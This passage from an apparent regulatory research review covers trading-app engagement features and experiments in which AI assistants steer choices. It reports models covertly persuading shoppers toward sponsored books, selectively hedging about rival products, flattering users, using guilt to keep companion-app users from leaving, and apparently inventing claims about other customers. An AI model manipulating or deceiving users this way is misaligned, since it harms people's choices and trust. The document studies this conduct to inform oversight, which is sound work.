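Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues (2025), in *Playing the market*, used records of 176,159 UK investors on several apps, covering seven months between November 2021 and November 2022. They also had credit files for 106,961 of these investors, which let them compare losses with income. They sorted the apps by how many engagement practices each used, counting one or none as low and five or more as high.

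The median customer of a high-feature app made seven times as many trades as the median customer of a low-feature app. Among customers of high-feature apps, 24% bought and sold the same investment within a day at least once, compared with 3.2% on low-feature apps. On low-feature apps, 7% of customers had a large loss, compared with about 10% on high-feature apps. The researchers define a large loss as losing more than 2% of income for the period on investments the customer had sold. Adjusting for age, gender and how long people had held their accounts widened the gap in large losses to 4.8 percentage points.

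Almost all of the worse performance was associated with cryptocurrencies and contracts for difference (CFDs), which only high-feature apps offered in this sample. When the researchers also adjusted for whether people had traded these products, the gap in large losses fell to 0.8 points and the differences in returns were no longer statistically significant. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply over these months, so the results might have been quite different in a calmer year.

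The features may have done little harm, and apps with many features may just have happened to sell riskier products. But the features may also have encouraged people to buy those products, in which case the adjustment would hide the harm they caused that way. The data can't show which explanation is right, and Gathergood and colleagues warn against reading their results as proof that the features cause losses.

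Customers of the two kinds of app also differed from the start. Those on high-feature apps were six years younger on average. Their median income was about £10,000 lower, and their median portfolio peaked at about £1,300, compared with £13,300 on low-feature apps. They were also more likely to be in financial distress (5.1% compared with 1.9%), such as being at least 90 days behind on a debt, though less likely than the general population. The researchers couldn't tell whether the distress came before or after the trading.

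The number of features in a trading app is a poor guide to how its customers fare. Only 4% of customers of apps with two to four features suffered a large loss, fewer than on low-feature apps. This is partly an effect of the measure, since people with small portfolios are less likely to lose 2% of their income. But these customers did worse than those of both low-feature and high-feature apps on investments they hadn't sold yet. If each extra feature did harm, their results should have fallen between those of the other two groups.

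The study also measured "potentially problematic engagement" using eight warning signs adapted from gambling research, such as trading several nights a month or more than once a day. On high-feature apps, 5.6% of customers showed three or four of these signs, compared with 0.21% on low-feature apps. Without CFD traders, the figure for high-feature apps drops to 1.5%, still about seven times the figure for low-feature apps. People with more warning signs also had worse returns, even after the researchers accounted for CFDs and cryptocurrencies. These results suggest that app features may encourage problematic trading, but people already drawn to gambling may choose apps with leaderboards and constant alerts.

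A better study could compare the same person's trades on two apps, using the 10% of investors who were active on more than one. This would remove many of these differences, but not all, since someone might keep a pension on one app and speculate on the other.

The researchers also asked the firms for any tests of how their features affected customers' trading and results, but none had run one by the end of 2022. Their apps were among the most popular trading apps in the country, and any of the firms could have measured these effects far better than an outside researcher using play money.

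### From more trades to lower returns

Regulators often argue that app features lead to losses because they make people trade more, and people who trade more earn less. The evidence for the second claim comes largely from Barber and Odean (2000), who studied customers of a US discount broker in the 1990s and found that the most active traders had lower returns. Each trade cost money, and frequent trading gives people more chances to make common mistakes.

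Both steps are reasonable, but together they don't prove that a notification costs anyone money. Many apps no longer charge commission, and Gathergood and colleagues note that it is unclear how strongly trading reduces returns without it. Investors still lose a little on each trade from the gap between buying and selling prices. The people who traded most in the 1990s had also chosen to do so, and an extra trade prompted by an alert might turn out better or worse than theirs.

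The Ontario Securities Commission recommends that regulators consider limiting points, top-traded lists, social feeds and copy trading because, it says, they can compromise investor protection. Its experiments show that these features change what people trade. It relies mostly on other research about frequent trading and herding to argue that this hurts them. The recommendation may well be right, but the experiments support it less directly than the Commission suggests.

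The artificial setting could bias the results in either direction. People with 50p at stake may trade for fun when they wouldn't with their savings, which would exaggerate the effects. The novelty of points and alerts may also wear off after five minutes. But real apps combine many features and use them for years, while the UK experiment tested each one alone. Ontario's participants had to copy trades by hand, whereas many real platforms copy them automatically. None of the experiments can show whether a feature leads someone to open an account or deposit more money, which may matter more than one or two extra trades.

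### What the investors wanted

Even a feature that lowers returns might not work against an investor's aims. Some people enjoy trading and accept that it costs them a little, much as others pay to watch football. To show that a feature worked against someone's aims, a researcher has to know what those aims were.

The UK experiment comes closest, because it paid people according to the money they ended up with. Notifications and points led them to make more trades, which reduced their pay, and all four features drew them away from copying strings of letters, which would have increased it. But people with the plain app also made 13.6 trades on average, when the best number was zero, so the features accounted for only a small part of the unprofitable trading. The participants may have misunderstood the game, or they may have found trading more fun than copying letters, which would be a reasonable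 choice with only 50p at stake.

Two surveys provide a little evidence from outside the laboratory. In an earlier FCA survey of 3,000 app users, people on apps with more of these features were more likely to invest in products that might exceed their appetite for risk. A separate survey, which Gathergood and colleagues cite, found that two in five investors had regretted buying a "hyped" investment. Neither survey shows that an app's design caused these outcomes, and people tend to regret investments that fall in value, whatever led them to buy.

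The more direct approach would be to tell investors how much a feature changes their trading and ask whether they want to keep it. Gathergood and colleagues say it is an open question whether people know about these effects and would be content with them. If most investors switched alerts off after learning that alerts made them trade 11% more, the case that alerts work against their aims would be much stronger. If most kept alerts on, the case for restricting them would rest on a regulator's view of what is good for investors.

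### What the results mean for the rules

In the experiments, notifications and points increased trading by 11% to 39%, even though they contained no recommendations. This undermines one defence of an advice-only rule, which is that people make up their own minds unless someone advises them.

A supporter of the rule can accept this and reply that influence isn't the same as harm. The losses on UK apps were concentrated among people who traded cryptocurrencies and CFDs, so a regulator could restrict those products and leave the notifications alone. The FCA already caps the leverage on CFDs. CIRO has also moved toward this approach, running a project with the Behavioural Insights Team from June 2025 to February 2026 on helping investors with high-risk choices. The project's final test was about the decision to open an account for crypto, options or borrowing to invest.

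That reply is strong when the product itself is dangerous. It doesn't help someone whom an app leads to an expensive version of an ordinary fund, because no regulator will ban a bond fund for charging 0.8%.

The same results count against a rule that restricts every engagement feature. A leaderboard of returns reduced trading in Ontario and did not significantly change the number of trades in the UK, while a leaderboard of diversification scores made portfolios slightly safer. Popularity data had an effect when shown as a short list but not as a table. A blanket restriction would ban some features for no benefit, along with a few that help. New York's approach of listing features would have a similar problem, since "leaderboard" covers designs with different effects.

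A broad duty to test features fits the evidence better than a broad ban. Their effects depend on details that a legislator can't predict but a firm can measure, and the UK firms had not measured them. A firm would have to measure more than the number of trades, since flashing prices had no effect on that number but took people's time and attention away from paid work.

For the savings example, the evidence is strongest on the message about the price rise, which closely resembles the notifications in these studies. It is weaker on the order of the funds. The UK researchers shuffled the investments for each participant to keep position from distorting the results, and Ontario's top-traded list combined position with popularity, so the effects of the two can't be separated. None of the regulators' experiments tested a pre-filled amount, one-sided caveats or a closing question, which are the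 features an AI assistant can most easily vary from one customer to the next.

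## Evidence from AI assistants

Experiments with AI assistants can test one-sided caveats, which the trading-app experiments left out, because researchers can instruct a model to describe some options more favorably than others and then count what people choose. These experiments leave little doubt that an assistant can redirect a large share of choices. They show less clearly how much of this effect comes from influence that falls short of advice, because a model instructed to persuade people usually makes recommendations too.

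### Five versions of a bookshop

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, which cost $7.40 on average. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books each person saw as "sponsored", so sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the others, and people who ignored the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

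Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

- Search placement. An ordinary search page showed ten books at a time, with two sponsored books at the top and no label.
- Chat placement. An assistant showed books in a row that people could swipe through. A sponsored book came first, but the assistant described every book neutrally.
- Open persuasion. The chat looked the same, but the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
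- Labelled persuasion. The model had the same aim, but the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products, and sponsored books carried a label.
- Hidden persuasion. The researchers told the model to persuade people subtly, so that they wouldn't notice.

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the shop had favoured. They could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Finally, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let participants choose again between the book and the $1.

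The detection score in the table is the share of the books a person named that were actually sponsored, averaged across people. Anyone who noticed nothing scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book once they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
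| Open persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

When the chat assistant listed a sponsored book first, people chose it 26.8% of the time. That is a third more than the 20% expected by chance, an increase a seller would welcome, but not significantly more than when the book was at the top of a search page. Instructing the assistant to persuade had a much larger effect, raising the figure to 61.2%. The result was similar for all five models in the experiment, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

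If the same held for funds as for books, the broker in the savings example would gain a little from listing its own funds first and far more from controlling how the assistant talks about them. But the comparison may understate the effect of order, because swiping through five books is easy, while someone reading a paragraph about funds might stop at the first name.

### How the models persuaded people

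Much of the persuasion was ordinary advice. Salvi and colleagues sorted the models' descriptions of books into eleven techniques. Under open persuasion, the models used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for other books, and linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 percentage points more often. A line such as "You'd love this one, given how much you enjoy slow mysteries" endorses a specific book, so an advice-only rule applied to a bookshop would cover it.

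The models also described rival books less favorably. They attached caveats or warnings to rivals 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored books, and gave rivals flat, perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Telling someone that a novel starts slowly doesn't endorse any other novel, although a reader who hears warnings about all but one book might infer an endorsement of that one.

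Selective hedging and thin descriptions best predicted whether the reader chose a sponsored book. Readers were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose one if the model hedged about every rival and never about the sponsored books than if it treated them all alike. The difference was 19 points for thin descriptions and 12 for appeals to the reader's tastes. Superlatives showed no significant association, probably because the models used them nearly every time, which left little to compare.

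These figures are correlations, because the researchers randomised the instruction to persuade but not the techniques, which the models chose as each conversation developed. If a reader had already come to prefer the sponsored book, the model might have said less about the others. The reader's preference would then have caused the thin descriptions, rather than resulting from them.

Multiplying each technique's association by how unevenly the models used it gives a rough estimate of about 11 points for caveats and 8 for thin descriptions, or 19 of the 34 points between open persuasion and chat placement. If the associations were causal, more than half of the effect would have come from techniques that an advice-only rule tends to miss. The true share could be much lower, and finding it would require an experiment that describes the sponsored book neutrally and randomly adds caveats to its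 rivals.

Supporters of an advice-only rule can fairly point out that position alone had little effect and that much of the other influence was recommendation. But their rule would still let a firm use the caveats and thin descriptions, which may well be more effective than the recommendations. The savings example used lopsided caveats in the same way, and these now look more worrying than the order of the funds.

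### Labels and detection

Only 22.3% of people who faced open persuasion reported any bias, and only 14.6% did when the intent to persuade was hidden. Those who noticed bias were usually right about which books the model had favoured, so the main difficulty was suspecting it in the first place.

To hide its persuasion, the model had to restrain it. It made half as many extra appeals to readers' tastes and described rival books almost as fully as sponsored ones. It dropped fewer of its caveats, perhaps because caveats sound honest. People still chose sponsored books at twice the rate expected by chance. A legal test based on what a reasonable customer would perceive will be hard to apply to influence that more than four in five customers don't notice.

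Warnings and labels made little difference. They reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The experiment was designed to detect differences of about ten points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. The labelled and unlabelled versions were also tested in separate studies two weeks apart, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. But more than half of the people who received a warning still chose a sponsored book, so labels are at best a weak protection.

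Salvi and colleagues suspect that people registered the labels without using them to discount what the chatbot said. Some models presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The detection score of 35.1% may understate what people noticed, since those who were told openly about the promotion might not have called it bias. The experiment tested labels on products inside an answer. Readers might find it easier to discount ads that are separate from the answer, which is how OpenAI promises to show them in ChatGPT.

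### Whether people stood by their choices

Between 30.3% and 38.7% of participants kept their book instead of taking the dollar, with no significant difference between versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that persuasion produced genuine conviction. That seems too strong, because about two-thirds of people in every version gave up a book worth around $7 for $1, so most of them can't have cared much which book they had.

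The test shows that persuasion didn't leave people with books they valued noticeably less. This supports the view that influence is not the same as harm, at least when the products are about equally good.

The second offer of the dollar comes close to telling people about an influence and asking whether they accept its result, which the research on trading apps did not do. Most people accepted the result. In the persuasion versions, the share keeping their book fell by about five points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it the first time. Those who gave it up may have liked the book less or resented the trick. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels, which suggests that the labels had not given them the information they wanted.

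### Framing a single fact

Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, tested framing more directly. They asked 529 people to choose among four instant coffees or four hotels in Vienna. All four options matched the person's stated preferences about equally well, but two also had eco-friendly packaging or an environmental certificate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote two sentences about each option.

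When the sentences left out the green feature, 51% of people chose one of the greener options, about the rate expected by chance. Stating the feature plainly raised this to only 54%. It rose to 69% when the text described a consequence, such as a certified hotel helping to preserve the planet, and to 67% when the text said many other customers had chosen the option for its green feature.

The plain version described the greener hotel as "also recommended for its Green Key certification". Although this was worded as an endorsement, it barely changed what people chose, while a sentence about consequences did change their choices. With only about 130 people in each group, the study can't rule out a moderate effect of the plain version. Still, whether a sentence contains a recommendation looks like a poor guide to how much it influences people.

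Both successful versions added content as well as changing the wording. One explained what the Green Key certificate is for, which is informative to someone who has never heard of it. The other added a claim about what other customers had done. The prompt gave the model no data on other customers, and the hotels had invented names, so the model seems to have made these claims up. The accuracy check covered only the text about the green feature. An ordinary rule against false statements would cover the version about other customers without any new duty.

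People who saw the more persuasive texts found the decision easier and were just as satisfied with it. So neither a firm nor a regulator could learn from satisfaction surveys that the firm's wording had changed what customers bought.

Each participant made only one, hypothetical choice. The greener options carried a visual badge whenever the text mentioned their green feature, because a pilot had found much weaker effects from text alone. The badge can't explain the differences between the three versions that had it, but an assistant that only writes text might have less influence than the study found.

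The same technique could protect the saver in the brokerage app. The assistant could say "The cheaper fund would leave you with about $3,300 more after 20 years" instead of "This fund charges 0.1% and that one 0.8%." If people respond to funds as they did to hotels, a duty to disclose fees would achieve little unless it also covered how the assistant describes them.

### Defaults and ready-made text

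None of these experiments offered people a pre-filled amount. The closest equivalent is a writing assistant that suggests the next few words. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people replied to a post in a simulated online discussion about social media. Some wrote unaided, while others saw grey text that continued their sentences. The text came from a model that the researchers had set to argue that social media is either good or bad for society. The suggestions affected users' own views.

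Biased suggestions from an AI assistant can change both what people write and what they believe afterwards, according to earlier findings cited in *Reactive Writers* (2026). The paper's explanation is that people who write with such an assistant stop searching their memories for ideas and start judging and elaborating on the ideas in front of them. A suggestion saves effort in the same way as a default, although the writer has to accept it for it to take effect, and the writer may never think of the alternative.

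Suggesting how to finish a sentence doesn't endorse a choice, so this influence clearly falls short of advice. It could also undermine the rules on advice. Suppose a brokerage app asks a customer to describe their goals. The customer types "I want my savings to", and the assistant suggests "grow quickly". An adviser who then recommends a risky fund can say that it fits the customer's stated objectives, even though software supplied them. The experiment concerned opinions and used a deliberately one-sided model, so it shows only that this kind of influence is possible.

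### Flattery

Flattery is partly framing, because it describes the user's actions favourably, and partly an engagement feature. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The study later appeared in *Science*, according to the Washington Examiner's *Your AI sycophant will see you now*.

The researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of the posts.

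In the main experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or one more willing to disagree. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and about half a point lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In a second experiment, 804 people read an invented dispute and a single reply, and the effects were larger.

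Telling a user "You did what was right for you" expresses approval of something they have already done, so it is hardly advice about what to do next. The flattering model could put people off apologising without mentioning an apology. Its replies also mentioned the other person less often, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may have kept users focused on themselves. If so, part of the effect came from what the model left out, as in the bookshop example.

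The experiments compared two assistants but had no group that used no assistant. Some of the difference may therefore come from the less flattering assistant making people more apologetic than they would have been alone. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, which may differ from what they did.

People rated the flattering replies 9% higher in quality, and training on such ratings can teach a model to flatter. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In the experiment with invented disputes, the researchers also varied whether the model sounded human or machine-like, and the effects held for both styles. This counts against Erickson's proposal to tie a company's duties to how human its assistant seems.

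### Keeping people from leaving

Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, provide the best evidence on timing and engagement. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied the moment a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in short chats on six apps and then say it was leaving.

On five of the six apps, 37.4% of the 1,000 replies used guilt, pressure or some other emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced no such replies in 200 attempts, so companies can evidently build a companion that doesn't use these tactics.

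The researchers then had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. After a neutral goodbye from the companion, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. After "But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.23. The headline figure is an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but the most effective tactic kept people for about 80 extra seconds.

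That tactic, the promise of one more thing, was also the furthest from advice because it contained no request. It worked through curiosity, and enjoyment explained none of its effect. A companion that said "Please don't leave, I need you!" was openly asking for a specific choice, and it kept people for only 42 seconds.

De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three-quarters of the people had repeated that they were leaving. Many stayed only to be polite. This is more direct evidence about what people wanted than the trading experiments offer, because the participants had just said what they intended to do. But they said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may have been in no hurry to leave.

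A further experiment suggests that customer backlash would tend to lead companies to drop the crude tactics but keep the most effective one, the promise of one more thing. In it, 1,137 people each read one of the exchanges. Needy or coercive replies made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The promise of one more thing had neither effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply.

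The brokerage assistant's closing question resembles this hook only loosely, because the assistant says what it is offering and the user hasn't tried to leave. The resemblance would be much closer if the assistant replied to "Thanks, that's all" with "There's one thing about your fund you should know".

### The order of questions

An assistant can also steer people's choices by what it asks before it shows any options. In an article for Bocconi University about his research with colleagues from Stanford and Reddit, the economist Martino Banchio gives the example of someone looking for a restaurant. The assistant asks whether they prefer meat or fish, then asks about style and budget, and by the end its questions have largely determined the choice.

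The same could happen with savings. An assistant that begins by asking "Which industries excite you?" will probably arrive at different funds from one that begins with "When will you need the money?" Both questions are reasonable, and neither is a recommendation.

Banchio also argues that an assistant steers best when it varies the order of its questions and suggestions, because it doesn't know the user's tastes and any fixed order fails with the users it doesn't suit. The article gives no figures, so it is better evidence that this kind of steering is possible than of how large its effect is. But if the argument is right, an assistant that steers well would rarely show two people the same sequence, and a regulator would learn little from any single conversation.

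There is also little evidence on how the order of options affects choices. Malthouse and colleagues cite older research on shopping software in which people concentrated on the top of the list. In the bookshop experiment, being listed first had only a modest effect.

### Agents that are themselves open to influence

When an AI agent makes the choice, the website's design can influence it. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 agents, running on six models, shop in a simulated grocery store. Without any nudge, the agents chose the target products half the time. This rose to 92% when the store pre-selected those products and 96% when it presented them as other shoppers' preference. For agents set to reason at length, the figures were 86% and 98%.

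The wording around a default matters too. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, gave seven models a pre-filled number in games about shared resources. The same model could follow the number closely under one wording and hardly at all under another. Models followed it less closely when the wording stressed that they were free to choose any number.

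Agents may also choose more expensive options than people would. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between hotel rooms for a user and worked out how much the models would implicitly pay for each feature. The amounts were generally higher than in an earlier study of human guests, and rose further when the prompt showed that the user had made expensive choices before. Several smaller models tended to pick whichever room came first.

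These results complicate duties that begin when a user delegates a task. Even a loyal agent might leave $10,000 in another company's order form because that amount was already filled in.

### What nobody has tested

All the experiments on people measured the effects of a single session. Repeated use could make people more sceptical or more trusting. The flattery results suggest that some users would become more trusting, since the people whom the model misled with the most flattery were also the most eager to return. An influence that affects few people in one conversation might affect many more over a year of daily conversations.

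The stakes were also low. Someone investing $10,000 has more reason to check an assistant's claims than someone choosing a $7 book, but may be less able to, because most people know what kind of novel they like, while many don't know what a bond fund is. Results were similar for coffee and hotels, which hints that purchase size matters little, but nobody in that study spent money. Salvi and colleagues list financial products among the cases that still need testing.

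The largest gap in the evidence is on influence that nobody told the model to exert. In most of these experiments, the researchers instructed the model to steer people in a particular direction. Flattery is a partial exception, because the 11 models flattered people without special instruction, and the flattering model in the live experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. These studies provide no comparable evidence on product recommendations. Salvi and colleagues deliberately cancelled out any tendency the models had to favour particular books by randomly choosing which books to sponsor.

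Models do seem to favour some brands. Malthouse and colleagues found that the brands in an answer changed when the prompt described a customer's needs, and that a brand missing from ordinary answers could appear once the prompt mentioned something distinctive about it. A saver who never mentions fees might therefore never see the cheap fund, though nobody decided to hide it. But the researchers recorded only the models' lists and did not ask anyone to choose from them. There is good reason to think that an outside company's fund sometimes comes first by accident, as in the variant of the savings example, but almost no evidence of how many people would choose the 0.8% fund as a result.

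## How influence below advice could be measured and judged

To work out how many people an assistant's list moved into the 0.8% fund, a tester must know how many would have bought it anyway. That number depends on the baseline, which is the presentation of options against which the tester measures an influence. Two people who agree on every fact about an app can still disagree about its effect because they have different baselines in mind.

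### Choosing a baseline

The effect of a design is the probability that people make a choice under the actual design, minus the probability that they make it under the baseline:

effect = P(choice | actual design) − P(choice | baseline)

One possible baseline is a list in random order. Every fund has the same chance of coming first, which isolates the effect of position. But this assumes the list contains the right funds and describes them fairly. A broker could leave out every cheap fund, shuffle the rest, and show no effect.

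Forced active choice means the user has to decide with nothing preselected or prefilled, for example by typing an amount into an empty box. It suits defaults but assumes that people have an answer ready. Someone with no idea how much to invest may type a round number or give up, and neither response reveals much about what they wanted.

A tester could also compare the design with settings the user picked, such as "sort by fee". This respects people's own aims, but it assumes they know what to ask for. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested flight-booking assistants whose instructions mildly favoured sponsored airlines. Of 23 models, 18 recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on other models, but had the user first make a short request for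 a neutral comparison table. Across ten open-weight models, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. Against that baseline, the ordinary answer raises the rate of sponsored recommendations by 45.9 percentage points, but few travellers would think to ask for a table.

The most natural baseline for measuring steering is the same assistant without its commercial aim. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled ad raised the share of answers choosing the advertised drug by 12.6 points, from 35% to 47.6%. If a tester had instead assumed an even split among, say, four drugs, the baseline would have been 25% and the effect would have looked almost twice as large. Using this baseline requires removing the commercial aim, which is easy when the aim comes from an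 ad. But a model that learned in training to favour certain brands will still favour them when no ad is present.

A baseline can also be persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) compared people who talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro with people who read information cards. The cards were slanted in the same direction as the model, so the study measured the effect of conversation relative to slanted reading. The model had its weakest effects on health choices, possibly because the health cards, which were presented as focus-group reviews, were unusually convincing.

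Suppose 45% of users buy the broker's own fund from the slanted list, compared with 30% from a randomly ordered list, 35% from the same assistant without the firm's instructions, and 8% from a list they sorted by fee. The effect is then 15, 10 or 37 percentage points, depending on the baseline. All three are correct, but a firm would presumably rather report 10, so a regulator should name the baseline before anyone collects data.

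### Swapping which option pays

A swap test avoids much of this argument because the options serve as baselines for each other. The tester randomly picks one option from a set to pay the provider and records what people choose, then repeats this with other options paying and nothing else changed. If people choose an option more often when it pays, the payment caused the increase.

Salvi and colleagues used this design in the bookshop experiment, where people would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time by chance. When the chat assistant only listed a sponsored book first, people chose one 26.8% of the time, which is 6.8 percentage points above chance. When it openly tried to persuade them, they chose one 61.2% of the time, or 41.2 points above chance. Out of 1,000 shoppers, about 200 would have chosen a sponsored book anyway, and persuasion added about 412 more.

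These figures measure steering, not harm. A reader steered from one good mystery to another at the same price may have lost nothing. To estimate harm, a tester also needs to know how much worse the promoted option is. If it cost each buyer $70 more than the alternative, 41.2 points of steering would cost users an average of $28.84 each.

The same test can detect steering that happens before the assistant shows any options. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, had one model ask a simulated shopper a question and a separate model choose between two products. The second model never learned which product had a sponsor. With a neutral question, it chose the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases. When Li told the first model to ask about the sponsor's strength and avoid the rival's, the share rose to 70%. The study is small and entirely synthetic, but it shows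 that even an unbiased ranking can produce a biased result if the earlier question was slanted.

To run a swap test, a tester must be able to change which option the system treats as paying. The test can also miss a bias from training, as can the comparison of ChatGPT accounts with and without ads. An assistant trained to favour the broker's own funds might still favour them after the tester changed which fund pays, so the broker would pass the test.

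### A swap test for the savings example

The broker could run its own version with 4,000 customers, each with about $10,000 to invest. The assistant shows them five bond funds with similar holdings and the same fee. For each customer, the software picks one fund at random and treats it as the one that earns the broker more. The broker then splits the customers at random into four groups of 1,000. The results below are invented.

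| What the assistant does | Chose the paying fund | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, same caveats for every fund | 20% | Baseline |
| Paying fund first | 26% | 6 points |
| Caveats only on rival funds | 38% | 18 points |
| Both | 47% | 27 points |

With groups this size, the margin of error on each difference is about four points, so even the effect of order is clear. With 100 people in each group, the margin would be about 12 points and the broker could easily conclude that order doesn't matter.

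Equal fees help isolate the effect of steering, but they also mean that nobody loses money. To estimate harm, the broker would repeat the test with the real fees. Suppose 12% of customers choose the 0.8% fund from the neutral list and 33% choose it from the slanted one. With the slanted list, 21 more customers in every 100 would each pay an extra $70 in the first year. That averages $14.70 per customer, or $1.47 million across 100,000 customers. The broker should refund the difference to anyone who paid more because of the experiment.

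The broker would need different comparisons to test other features. It could leave the amount box empty for half its customers, then compare how much each group invests and how many in each group sell within a month because they need the cash. It could also delay the message about the price rise by a week for a random half, and drop the closing question for another random half.

In the variant, where an outside company's fund comes first by accident, there is no payment to swap, so a tester could swap the names of the expensive fund and its cheap equivalent without moving the fees or descriptions. If the same name still comes first, the model is probably responding to a familiar brand rather than to the facts about the fund.

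### Whether people notice

In a noticing test, the tester asks people after they have chosen whether anything pushed them toward an option and, if so, which one. The tester needs to know what the influence was and to have a comparison group that faced none, because some people will suspect bias even where there is none. In the search version of the bookshop, people who reported bias named a sponsored book 24.4% of the time, which is close to the rate expected from guessing.

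An influence that people fail to notice isn't always wrong, as with a pre-selected cheap fund. Noticing an influence is also different from resisting it. *AI Watchdog* tested 150 people in conversations that contained scripted manipulative tactics, and 80% of participants flagged none. Brief, well-timed warnings cut the share of slanted recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7% without a corresponding rise in flagging, so a regulator that relied on the noticing test alone would have judged the warnings useless. The tactic people flagged most often was the assistant's claims to human feelings or experiences (14% of the time), yet compliance with it was still 73.3% across all participants, whether or not they flagged it.

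### Whether people endorse the choice once they know

In an endorsement test, the tester tells people what the influence was and how much it typically changes choices, then lets them choose again without penalty. A control group also chooses again but gets no explanation, since a few people will change their minds anyway. In the bookshop experiment, most people stood by their choice after learning about the sponsorship, but there was no such control group.

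The test needs an accurate account of the influence. "We pre-selected the cheapest fund to save you money" and "we relied on your not checking" can describe the same default, but people would probably react to them differently. People may also give up a good choice because they resent being tricked.

More seriously, an influence can change the standard people judge by. Suppose the assistant has convinced a novice that fees hardly matter. The novice then learns that the broker put its own fund first, doesn't mind, and keeps the fund. The test would count this as an endorsement, even though it rests on something the assistant taught them.

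### Whether outcomes are worse by people's own goals

In an outcomes test, the tester records people's goals before the assistant says anything and scores each option by how well it meets those goals. The tester then randomly assigns people to the actual design or the baseline and compares the scores of the options they choose.

In the closest experiment, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people financial or emotional decisions with four options, one designed to be the best. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), two kinds of adviser with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option raised the odds that people preferred one by roughly five to eight times. In the financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% of people still called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5%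 for the neutral one. Satisfaction ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring outcomes. But the researchers decided which option was best, so the study didn't quite judge choices by people's own goals.

A transcript alone may not reveal those goals. In one of Li's examples, two simulated shoppers want headphones. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, and both truthfully answer "wearing comfort". It picks the same pair for both, which is right for the shopper who does care most about comfort. The other shopper cares far more about a feature the assistant never asked about, and would have been better off with the other pair. An auditor reading the two identical conversations could not tell which shopper got the wrong product.

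Automated judges can make the same mistake. An AI judge checked 20 slanted conversations and rated them all consistent because each recommendation fitted the shopper's answer, even though the shopper ended up clearly worse off in five of them. The judge did better when it assessed whether the question had covered the important trade-off, and marked all 20 as failing.

Luck can also make a poor choice look good. An expensive fund may beat a cheap one for a year, and someone who sold in a panic may have avoided a crash. A fair test would compare fees, risk and suitability at the time of the choice, as well as the final balance.

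### Design records and optimisation targets

The remaining test concerns how the company built the feature. An investigator collects the system prompts, ranking code, A/B test results and the measures used to train or select the model, then traces what the company was trying to increase, what it knew about the effect on users and what it did with that knowledge. If a broker tested two lists and kept the one that sold more of its own funds despite higher costs to customers, it would have difficulty claiming that the result was accidental.

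Records can make a product look worse or better than it is. In one version of Li's experiment, the questioning model was told that the platform would gain from a particular product, but was also instructed to stay helpful. An investigator might well object to that prompt, yet sponsored choices stayed at 40%, the same as with a neutral question. In the variant, records would not show anyone wanting the expensive fund first, because nobody did. Some companies will also write less down if they expect investigators to read their files.

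An investigator would need a system's code and logs as well as the company's written account of them. When Maier and colleagues rebuilt the flight experiment from its published description, they gave the judging model too little room to answer. That one setting made the rate of sponsored recommendations appear to be 4.7%, when they had expected about 65%.

### What existing evaluations catch

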